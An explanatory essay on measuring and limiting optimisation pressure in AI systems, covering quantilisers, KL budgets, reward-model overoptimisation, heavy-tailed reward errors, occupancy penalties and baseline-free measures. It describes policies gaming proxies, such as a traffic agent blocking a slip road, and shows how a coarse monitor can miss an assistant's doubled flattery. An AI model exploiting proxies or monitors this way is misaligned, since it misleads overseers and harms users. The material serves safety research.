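### Four policies and one baseline

Even with the same baseline, which policy is the most extreme can depend on the measure used. Suppose each possible action has a negligible baseline probability and no two have the same proxy score. A quantiliser with *q* = 1/1024 makes each action in its top fraction 1,024 times as likely as under the baseline, so its KL divergence from the baseline is log₂ 1024 = 10 bits.

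A quantiliser that samples from the top 1/1024 of the baseline distribution has a KL divergence of 10 bits from the baseline, but its expected number of bits of optimisation is higher. The worst action it might choose, at the boundary of the top 1/1024, scores 10 bits, and the average is 10 + 1/ln 2, or about 11.4 bits. Even the baseline scores about 1.4 bits on average, although its divergence from itself is zero. A 10-bit limit on KL divergence would therefore permit this quantiliser, but a 10-bit limit on expected bits of optimisation would forbid it.

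In best-of-*n* sampling, another common method, a model writes *n* responses and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. A response can be selected only if it is among the *n* drawn, so it is at most *n* times as likely as in a single draw. Best-of-1,024 sampling therefore has the same guarantee about hidden cost as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/1024. By Taylor's theorem on quantilisers, its expected proxy score can't be higher than the quantiliser's.

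The table compares these policies with the baseline and with a usually harmless policy, which copies the baseline nine times in ten and otherwise acts as a quantiliser with *q* = 1/2^20, about one in a million.

| Policy | Largest rise in any action's probability | KL divergence (bits) | Expected bits of optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0 | 1.4 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 1/1024 | 1,024-fold | 10 | 11.4 |
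| Best of 1,024 | 1,024-fold | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Usually the baseline, sometimes extreme | about 105,000-fold | 1.5 | 3.4 |

The last policy looks much milder than the quantiliser when measured by either KL divergence or expected bits, yet it could have about 105,000 times the baseline's expected hidden cost. KL divergence is an average, so a policy that rarely does something extreme can still have a low KL divergence.

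A KL budget provides much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantiliser with the same divergence. If the baseline's chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a quantiliser with a divergence of 10 bits has a chance of at most about one in a thousand. Other policies with the same divergence can have a chance as high as about 55%.

The figure of 8.6 bits for best-of-1,024 sampling comes from a standard formula, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which uses natural logarithms and so gives the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is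 accurate when every output is so improbable that the model is unlikely to produce the same one twice in *n* tries. Long responses often meet this condition, but one-word answers may not.

### KL divergence as a ruler

The best-known use of KL divergence to measure optimisation is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how far a model can optimise a proxy before its true performance falls. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies with either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning.

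As KL divergence from the initial model increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. The gain in gold score from best-of-*n* sampling closely followed *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the proxy model. For reinforcement learning, the formula was *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. According to this formula, the gain is greatest at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*. Because *d* is a square root, using a KL budget four times the optimal size would eliminate the gain.

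Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to get the same rise and fall in gold score, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with little divergence.

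*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. But a divergence that is safe for one model can harm another, so an engineer can't simply reuse a KL budget that worked for a different model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes training three sizes of the Pythia model without a KL penalty. The smallest and largest reached a range of divergences without immediately collapsing, but the middle one over-optimised severely at similar divergences.

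The evidence on whether a KL penalty helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't measurably improve the score at a given divergence, though they cautioned that this could depend on the training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that the penalty produced much better models with an ordinary proxy, but was unnecessary with a reward model trained to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses. These findings are compatible, because stopping early is also much better than training for too long.

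The most recent extension connects the budget to the data used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied a simplified model in which response quality follows a normal distribution and a proxy learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of responses. They proved that the best achievable gain over the baseline grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and log *M*. The budget should therefore grow in line with log *M*. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, only about doubles log *M*, which justifies about twice the budget and, by the formula, gives a gain about 40% larger.

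Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of log *M* explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold scores, and it fitted clearly better than *M* or the square root of *M*. For the smallest proxy models, log *M* itself fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the main finding that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns.

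The formula also depends on the baseline. In the proof, the baseline produces responses regardless of their quality, and the gain is the improvement over the baseline's average quality. The proof also requires good responses to become rare as quickly as in a normal distribution.

### Heavy tails

A KL budget may not limit expected reward at all if rewards are heavy-tailed under the baseline, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case there are policies with an expected reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the baseline as small as you like.

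Suppose a baseline response has a 1/*t*³ chance of scoring above *t*, for any *t* of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. Suppose also that a policy nearly always behaves like the baseline, but with probability 10/*t* gives a response that scores above *t*. For *t* = 1,000, it gives such a response 1% of the time, which raises the average score by about 15, and its KL divergence from the baseline is about 0.22 bits. For *t* = 1,000,000, it gives such a response only once in 100,000 times. The average still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0004 bits.

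A quantiliser with *q* = 0.001 would also have an average score of 15 on this baseline, but its divergence would be about 10 bits. If the baseline were not heavy-tailed, with a chance e^−*t* of scoring above *t*, the same method would require about 14 bits however large *t* was.

These enormous scores may come entirely from errors in the reward model, so that the policy gets a huge proxy reward while doing no more good than the baseline. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They proved that such policies exist but don't claim that training will usually find them. If the errors are light-tailed rather than heavy-tailed, and unrelated to true value, then in theory relaxing the KL penalty makes the policy's true value grow without limit, as long as true value has no upper bound.

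Whether rewards are heavy-tailed depends on the baseline as well as the reward model, as Kwa and colleagues' experiments illustrate. They first generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments language models process). A small reward model's scores for these looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Scores from a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, were ambiguous: one outlier suggested a heavy tail, but another test was consistent with a light one. They then had a language model, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's scores for these looked light-tailed.

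Kwa and colleagues give the second result more weight, because a chatbot is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens. That seems right, although the two sets also differed greatly in length, so the baseline's writing style may not explain all of the difference. They also searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of divergence, and this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. None of this rules out a heavy tail further out. A sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about responses that occur once in a billion, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

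Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either. Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall as optimisation increased, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because responses with large errors also tend to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason that training on imperfect reward models has worked so far.

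One remedy is to use a measure that gives more weight to large rises in probability, such as a Rényi divergence of order above 1. At order 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. As the order increases, the actions whose probability has risen most count for more, and in the limit only the largest rise counts, which is what a quantiliser restricts. At order 2, the usually harmless policy in the table has a divergence of 13.4 bits, compared with 10 for the quantiliser, so it now ranks as the more extreme of the two. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a formula for best-of-*n* sampling at each order. For *n* = 1,024, the formula gives at most 9 bits at order 2.

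*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that with any order above 1, a fixed budget keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of tails, including some heavy tails but none as heavy as the 1/*t*³ tail in the example.

Some experiments also support this approach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tests the chi-squared divergence, which ranks policies in the same order as the Rényi divergence of order 2, in several simulated environments where agents can exploit the proxy. A chi-squared penalty often led to higher true reward than a KL penalty, and the results depended less on the exact size of the penalty.

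## How the description of actions changes the measurement

A baseline that treats all options as equally likely is undefined until somebody decides what counts as one option. Two lists of the same options can produce very different baselines.

### Four plans on three lists

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, and the proxy is the number of patients on the list. The AI can text patients appointment reminders, open the clinic on Saturdays, hire another doctor, or delete everyone from the list. Deletion, the extreme plan, ranks best because it reduces the number to zero. If the four plans are equally likely, the chance of doing that well is ¼, so deletion scores 2 bits.

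The engineer who draws up the list might enter deleting everyone as twelve separate plans, one for each month of the year. The list then has fifteen entries, twelve of which are deletions. The chance of doing as well as deletion is now 12/15, so deletion scores about 0.3 bits. Another engineer might enter deletion once but include thirteen wordings of the reminder. Deletion is then one of sixteen entries and scores 4 bits.

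| List | Entries | Baseline probability of deletion | Bits | How often a quantiliser with *q* = ½ deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plans | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 50% |
| Deletion split by month | 15 | 12/15 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Reminder split by wording | 16 | 1/16 | 4 | 12.5% |

A cap of 1 bit would allow deletion on the list that separates the months and forbid it on the other two. Neither engineer has made a mistake, since the staff may care about the month and the patients about the wording. We could require separate entries to differ in some way that matters, but then we would need to know what matters before we could measure anything.

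If deletion has *k* entries and the other plans have *m* in total, deletion scores log₂(1 + *m*/*k*) bits. Adding entries for deletion or the other plans can bring this score as close as you like to any positive number.

The same trick can produce almost any baseline. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) represents a baseline with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 as six equally likely elements in groups of one, three and two. This works for any baseline whose probabilities are fractions, and fractions can approximate the rest. For example, the thrifty travellers took the cheapest of eight flights half the time. Suppose the booking agent lists each empty seat instead of each flight, and the flights, from cheapest to most expensive, have 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 seats left. Treating all 128 seats as equally likely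 gives exactly the travellers' baseline.

### Bertrand's paradox

These lists rely on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give two possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to expect one more than the other. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a well-known problem for this principle. If we draw a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on its edge), what is the chance that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle?

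If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the answer is 1/4. The first method treats all endpoints as equally likely, the second all distances from the centre, and the third all midpoints. A machine that reliably drew long chords would score 1.58, 1 or 2 bits, depending on the method.

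The physicist Edwin Jaynes replied in 1973 that the problem does have a single answer. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if we move or resize the circle, and only the method that gives 1/2 meets this condition. This is a good reply for circles, but it helps much less with the hospital, because nothing about hiring a doctor or deleting a list corresponds to moving a circle. Ranking plans by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them would avoid the need for symmetry, but someone would have to choose the programming language.

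### Renaming, merging and splitting

KL divergence avoids part of this problem. It depends only on how the policy's probabilities compare with the baseline's, so renaming or reordering the actions leaves it unchanged. Gottwald and Braun require this of every measure of distance from a baseline. Splitting an action is also harmless if its total probability under the baseline stays the same. Suppose the baseline deletes the waiting list with probability ¼ and chooses each month with equal probability. A policy that always deletes the list and chooses the month in the same way is 2 bits from this baseline, whether or not we list the months separately. The hospital's lists caused trouble because each new list reset the baseline.

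Merging actions, by contrast, can reduce the measured divergence. Training changed the probabilities that the assistant that reviews business plans would give a frank, noncommittal or flattering reply from ½, ¼ and ¼ to ¼, ¼ and ½, a divergence of ¼ bit. If a monitor records only whether the assistant gave an opinion, frank and flattering replies fall into one category. The assistant gave an opinion ¾ of the time both before and after training, so the divergence in the monitor's records is zero, although flattery has doubled.

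This illustrates the data-processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves for KL divergence and the wider Rényi family. Processing the results in any way, such as merging categories, can lower the divergence but never raise it. The theorem also covers the largest rise in probability, which a quantiliser limits.

For KL divergence, we can calculate exactly how much a coarse description leaves out:

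divergence between actions = divergence between categories + average divergence within categories,

where the average weights each category by how often the policy chooses it. For the assistant, the divergence between categories is zero. Within the category of opinions, which the assistant chooses ¾ of the time, the divergence is ⅓ bit, and ¾ × ⅓ gives the missing ¼.

A finer description can also make a policy look more extreme by recording details that don't matter. Suppose half of the assistant's flattering replies ended with an exclamation mark before training, and all of them do afterwards. Recording the punctuation raises the divergence from ¼ bit to ¾ bit, so exclamation marks account for most of the assistant's apparent departure from the baseline.

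A divergence measured from a coarse description is therefore only a lower bound on the divergence under any finer description. If the divergence measured from the monitor's records is 5 bits, any finer description would give at least 5 bits. The policy may still have changed a great deal even if the measured divergence is zero.

The quantiliser's guarantee has the same weakness. Suppose the hospital's quantiliser chooses between broad categories, such as contacting patients or hiring staff, and a separate program then works out the details. The quantiliser might make "contact patients" at most twice as likely as it was under the baseline. But if the separate program writes texts that frighten people into giving up their appointments, the probability of a frightening text may have risen a millionfold. The guarantee limits harm only if the separate program fills in the details as the baseline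 would.

Describing actions as finely as possible often doesn't solve this. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) shows that dividing a continuous range of possibilities into enough pieces brings the measured divergence as close as you like to its full value. However, the full value is often infinite. Suppose a heating system can choose any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees, all equally likely under the baseline, and a policy always chooses exactly 20. The policy's divergence is 3.3 bits with bands one degree wide, 6.6 with bands of a tenth of a degree, and 13.3 with bands of a thousandth, and it grows without limit as the bands narrow.

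Carey points out that on a continuous range, every exact action has a baseline probability of zero, so a system that settles on one best action has no guarantee limiting its hidden cost, even if it chose that action partly for its resemblance to human behaviour. Bits of optimisation don't have this problem. If the proxy rewards warmth, temperatures of 20 degrees or more take up half the range, so 20 degrees scores 1 bit however finely we measure.

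### When measures agree

Some comparisons don't depend on which measure of distance we use. Gottwald and Braun define an ordering of policies relative to a baseline, starting from the list of equally likely entries described above. If we can turn policy A into policy B, apart from the order of the entries, by repeatedly moving probability from an entry that has less to one that has more, then B is further from the baseline than A. Economists devised the original version of this ordering to compare unequal distributions of income. Whenever B is further away in this sense, it is also further away under every measure in a large family that includes KL and chi-squared divergence.

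The baseline always ranks lowest in this ordering, and no other policy ties with it. Choosing a baseline therefore means choosing which behaviour counts as no optimisation, whichever of these measures we use.

But the ordering leaves many pairs of policies unranked. Suppose the baseline gives three replies equal probability, one policy gives them ½, ¼ and ¼, and a second gives them 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The first policy has moved further from the baseline if we measure the largest rise in probability, because it makes one reply 1.5 times as likely, while the second makes none more than 1.2 times as likely. The second has moved further if we measure the largest fall, because it cuts one reply to 0.6 of its baseline probability, while the first cuts none below 0.75. The quantiliser with *q* = 1/1024 and the policy that usually copies the baseline but is occasionally extreme are also unranked, which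 is why KL divergence and the largest rise in probability ranked them differently.

### From single steps to whole plans

Most agents act many times, so a description must also specify whether an action is one step or the whole sequence. With KL divergence, the values for the steps add up exactly to the value for the sequence. Picking one option out of 1,024 equally likely ones has a divergence of 10 bits, whether the agent does it all at once or by halving the options ten times. Chi-squared divergence gives 1,023 for the single choice but only 1 for each halving, or 10 in total. Gottwald and Braun prove that for a broad class of divergences the steps never add up to more than the whole, and that only KL divergence and its multiples always add up exactly. Under the other measures, a system can seem much less extreme if we assess its steps separately.

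The same thing happens with a quantiliser. If it picks from the top half of the baseline at each step, it at most doubles the probability of any action. Over 1,000 steps the doublings multiply, so a whole plan can become 2^1000 (a 302-digit number) times as likely as under the baseline.

Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share in the same small firm at each step. The baseline buys half the time and sells half the time, and the proxy always favours buying, so a quantiliser with *q* = ½ buys every time. No single purchase is unusual, but after 1,000 steps the agent has gained 1,000 shares and may control the firm, whereas the baseline would usually end within about 60 shares of where it began. The KL divergence from the baseline is only 1 bit for each step, but 1,000 bits for the whole plan.

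If no plan may be more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the baseline, a quantiliser working step by step could raise the probability of each step by only about 0.7%. It would have to pick from the top 99.3% at every step, which is barely different from copying the baseline.

Whether this matters depends on how the harm arises. If every trade does a little harm regardless of the others, then doubling the probability of each trade at most doubles the total expected harm. Taylor's original work on quantilisers includes a case like this, with a series of independent decisions whose costs add up. The limit on single steps fails when the harm comes from the combination, as when many small purchases together give the buyer control of a firm.

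People who discuss quantilisers often object that individually ordinary actions can add up to an extraordinary plan. Ranking whole plans and picking from the best would address this, but it may make the system useless for the most ambitious tasks. If nobody has a plan that would cure a certain cancer, the top 1% of human plans won't contain a cure. A system that takes a hundred steps, each among the best 1% of what a person might do next, could arrive at a plan no person has had. Its designers may want this, but the guarantee then limits the increase in a plan's probability only to a factor of 100^100, so they would need some other reason to think the system safe.

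Treating whole plans as actions also requires far more data. Carey notes that an "action" must be a complete policy for playing the game if the guarantee is to apply to the three games in the 2019 experiments. The 380 pinball recordings contain many separate moves, but only 380 whole games to rank.

### Limiting visits to states

A compromise is to limit how often the system gets into each situation. Quantilal policies do this for an agent that moves between a finite number of states, with its actions affecting which state comes next. The designers suppose that each state carries some unknown penalty, which is never negative and averages at most 1 under the baseline. The agent then looks for the policy with the best result in the worst case. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose visits have increased most, so the agent maximises

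(expected reward) − η × (largest ratio of its visits to a state to the baseline's visits),

where η sets how seriously it takes the penalty.

An ordinary quantiliser can go down a ranked list of actions and stop. This method doesn't work for a quantilal policy, because an agent can't visit whatever mixture of states it likes; to reach one state, it may have to pass through several others. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can still find an exact solution in time polynomial in the size of the problem, if rewards lose a fixed fraction of their value with each step into the future.

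This limit works well for the trading agent if the state includes the number of shares the agent holds. Always buying leads to a holding of 1,000 shares, which the baseline reaches with probability 1/2^1000, so the penalty is enormous. If the state records only the latest trade, always buying only raises the frequency of "has just bought" from ½ to 1. The largest ratio is then 2, so the policy appears as mild as a single purchase.

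### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

*Correlated Proxies* reports experiments that compare the two kinds of limit. One uses the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time, with later visits counting for less. If reward depends only on the current state and action, the occupancy measure determines a policy's expected reward. The other is the usual KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions in each state and averages the result over time.

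The average divergence per step can be small even when a policy makes a harmful outcome much more likely. Suppose an agent starts in a safe state, and at each step the baseline has a 0.1% chance of moving it to a harmful state that it can't leave. A new policy raises that chance to 1%. The divergence between the action probabilities is only about 0.02 bits per step, but the chance of ending up in the harmful state within 100 steps rises from about 10% to 63%.

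*Correlated Proxies* proves that this problem affects almost every penalty on action probabilities. For any choice of divergence, and however steeply the penalty rises, there is an environment where a policy can improve its penalised score while its true reward falls below the baseline's. The proof uses a trap much like the one above, with a time horizon long enough to make the average divergence negligible. Summing the divergences over the whole run would avoid that dilution. In the example, the sum over 100 steps is about 1.3 bits.

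A penalty on occupancy has a positive guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the baseline, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the baseline, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)).

If training makes the right-hand side positive, the policy is better than the baseline. In some environments training cannot do this, even though better policies exist, and the guarantee does not cover a policy that does anything the baseline never does. Designers also need an estimate of *r*, so they have to judge the true reward for at least a sample of the baseline's behaviour.

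The experiments covered four realistic tasks and a small grid world, each with its own baseline:

- **Traffic:** The system controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The true reward is for short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. The baseline imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** The system sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The baseline imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments really used.
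- **Glucose:** The system gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin. The baseline imitates a conventional controller.
- **Language model:** A small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward. The baseline is the model before this stage of training.

The researchers trained each system five times at each of several penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength. Higher values are better, so −1 is better than −2. The occupancy penalties here cover both states and actions.

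| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions |
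| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every system exploited its proxy. In the traffic task, a car stopped permanently on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone behind it stuck. Waiting one more second on a slip road is normal, but human drivers rarely wait there indefinitely.

The glucose task shows most clearly how the description of actions affects the measurement. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the baseline's action probabilities, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalties on actions therefore did no better than the baseline, while penalties on occupancy achieved most of the improvement from training on the true reward. Changing from KL to chi-squared made little difference by comparison. In the traffic task, penalties on actions already worked quite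 well, and in the pandemic task, even penalties on occupancy fell far short of training on the true reward.

For the language model, where only the divergence could differ, chi-squared had a slightly better median than KL and a larger advantage in reliability. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the baseline's, those trained with chi-squared won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one run exploited the proxy.

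These results don't show that one description is correct. The researchers also tried penalties on states alone. In the pandemic task these did better than penalties on states and actions together, reaching −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared. In traffic, the chi-squared version scored −2.18, barely better than the baseline, and the KL version varied widely between runs. The table also somewhat overstates how well every method would do in practice, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, which designers normally can't observe. Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities. The researchers had to train a second network to tell the policy's behaviour from the baseline's, and use its output to estimate the divergence.

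The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers a single prompt, because the prompts are the same before and after training and only the answers can differ. *Correlated Proxies* shows that for KL divergence they are still equivalent if each token counts as a separate action and the per-token divergences are added up, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The penalties generally differ once a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its surroundings can respond unpredictably and different sequences of actions can lead to the same situation.

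An engineer who wants to limit such an agent must decide what counts as a state. If a state is a record of every message and command, the limit also applies to harmless changes of phrasing. If a state is only the company's bank balance, the agent can say anything to customers.

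## Can optimisation be measured without a baseline?

Bits of optimisation, quantile limits and KL budgets all compare a system with a baseline probability distribution chosen in advance. Researchers have proposed other measures that might not need a baseline: how good the result is, how reliably the system reaches it, what happens inside the system, or how much work it does. If any of these can be used without a baseline to rank systems by how hard they optimise, then the concept of extreme optimisation does not depend on one.

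### Measuring the result by its utility

The amount of utility a system gains can't by itself measure optimisation, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Multiplying all its values by ten, or adding five to each, leaves every choice the agent would make unchanged. A gain of 20 units therefore has no clear size, like a temperature rise of 20 degrees when nobody has specified Celsius or Fahrenheit.

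*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) expresses utility in bits. The idea comes from data compression, where an efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, as Morse code uses one dot for the letter E and four symbols for Q. If something has probability *P*, its ideal description is −log₂ *P* bits long. Wentworth imagines a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the states of the world an agent likes best. Optimising then means changing the world so that it takes fewer bits to describe with this code.

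To build the code, choose any positive number α and give each state *x* the probability

*P*(*x*) = 2^(α*u*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *u*(*x*) is the state's utility and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* is then log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits long. Since log₂ *Z* is the same for every state, the action with the shortest expected description is also the one with the highest expected utility. *P* isn't a baseline, because it represents what the agent wants and not what would otherwise have happened.

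Suppose a builder values a finished house at 2, a half-built one at 1 and a pile of timber at 0:

| State | Utility | Bits if α = 1 | Bits if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 2 | 0.81 | 0.001 |
| Half-built house | 1 | 1.81 | 10.001 |
| Pile of timber | 0 | 2.81 | 20.001 |

Turning the timber into a house saves 2 bits with the first code and 20 with the second, although both codes represent the same preferences. A cap of 10 bits would therefore allow the house under the first code and forbid it under the second. As MacDermott explains in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the difference in bits between two actions equals their difference in utility, so rescaling the utility function rescales the bits.

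Wentworth also splits the expected description length into the entropy of the world, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the world's KL divergence from *P*. If the entropy is fixed, maximising utility means making the world look as much like *P* as possible. Strong optimisers therefore score low on this divergence, which measures distance from a goal, whereas they score high on a KL budget, which measures distance from a baseline.

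Wentworth's measure doesn't depend on how we list the outcomes. If we listed the timber as a thousand different piles, every description would grow by the same amount, and the house would still save 2 bits. We only have to fix the unit, for example by declaring the gap between two particular outcomes to be one bit. But a cap on these bits would be a cap on utility, so it would have the same weakness as the capped utility function for the pink car.

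### Six requirements

Later in 2023, MacDermott and colleagues looked for a measure that would use utilities without depending on their arbitrary scale. In their set-up, an action replaces a default distribution over outcomes with a new one. They wanted a score with six properties:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
2. Multiplying the utilities by a positive number doesn't change the score.
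3. Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change it either.
4. An action scores zero if it leaves expected utility at the default level.
5. An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
6. Choosing at random between two actions scores the average of their scores, weighted by their chances.

They proved that any measure with all six properties is expected utility, with its zero at the default's average and some rule for choosing the unit. For example, we could divide the gain over the default by the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If the default yields 3 units on average, an action yields 5, and outcomes range from 0 to 8, the action scores (5 − 3)/8, or ¼. Multiplying every utility by ten gives 20/80, which is also ¼.

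The theorem assumes a default distribution, so it doesn't show that a measure needs a baseline. But it shows how little we can learn about extremes from such a score. In the example, the score depends on the default only through its average, so a plan that gains 2 units scores ¼ whether it is an everyday plan or one that the default would produce once in a billion tries. The unit also depends on outcomes that can't happen. If someone adds an impossible catastrophe worth −72 to the list of outcomes, the range grows to 80 and the score falls to 1/40.

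Bits of optimisation lack the first, fourth and fifth properties. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes scores 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is lower.

One reader doubted that a measure should have the fifth property. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the robbery doesn't obviously take less optimisation. This is a good objection if the measure is used as a cap, because a cap should rule out a strange and difficult plan even when a dull one would get a better result.

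### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth property instead. Garrabrant's measure is based on disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from the default, whatever the goal. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that could have achieved an expected utility at least as high as the action's. MacDermott and colleagues use KL divergence to measure the disturbance and prove that the resulting measure has the other five properties.

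Suppose a room would be tidy by default with probability ¼, and a robot that cares only about tidiness raises this to ½. In MacDermott and colleagues' version, which averages over the default's probabilities, the score is

¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ ½) + ¾ × log₂(¾ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.19 bits.

If the owner would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the robot scores zero. So this measure needs a baseline as much as a KL budget does.

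It also depends on which distribution comes first. If we average over the default's probabilities, a robot that is certain to tidy the room scores infinitely many bits, because a mess has a ¾ chance under the default and no chance under the robot. If we average over the robot's probabilities, as a KL budget does, the same robot scores 2 bits, which is also its score in bits of optimisation.

Garrabrant's measure counts only the least disturbance that would have been enough to achieve the result, so unnecessary actions don't raise the score. That makes sense for judging skill, but it is a drawback when the measure is used to set a cap. If the robot demolished the house next door on its way to tidying the room, it would score no higher than one that only tidied the room. Total disturbance is more useful for limiting damage.

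### Returning to a target

Wentworth borrows the example of a house from Alex Flint, whose account of optimisation starts from physical systems instead of preferences. Builders can start from many different piles of timber and end up with much the same house. If someone moves the timber ten feet to the left, they still build the house. On Flint's account, a system optimises if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Applying this definition doesn't require an estimate of what would have happened without the builders.

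Whether a system counts as optimising depends on which disturbances we consider, and someone has to choose them. A heating system returns a room to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but not after someone cuts the power. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, but not after someone turns the bowl over.

A list of disturbances is still less than a baseline, because it doesn't specify how likely each one is. It does allow some comparisons of strength. If one system recovers from every disturbance that another recovers from, and from others as well, it is more robust whatever the probabilities. But many pairs of systems can't be compared this way. One building crew may cope with storms but not theft, while another does the reverse. To decide which is the stronger optimiser, we have to weigh storms against theft, and the obvious way is by how often each happens.

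We again need weights to measure how small the target is. If builders can start from any of 1,024 arrangements of timber and always end with the same house, they have narrowed the possibilities by 10 bits, but only if every arrangement has equal weight.

For some safety purposes, a short list without weights may be enough. Designers who mainly want to know whether people can stop an AI could try switching it off, changing its instructions and cutting its funding. An AI that reaches its target despite all three is worrying, even if the target was so likely anyway that reaching it counts as almost no bits of optimisation. This test needs no baseline, but it measures only how hard the AI is to stop. An AI that people can easily stop may still do extreme things before they notice.

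### Looking for a search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by how it works. A system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on a goal represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser by this test because it doesn't search for anything, but the person who designed it was one.

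This definition needs no baseline, but it only classifies a system as an optimiser or not. A chess program that evaluates ten moves and one that evaluates ten billion both count as optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists, which makes it hard to tell whether a given neural network is one.

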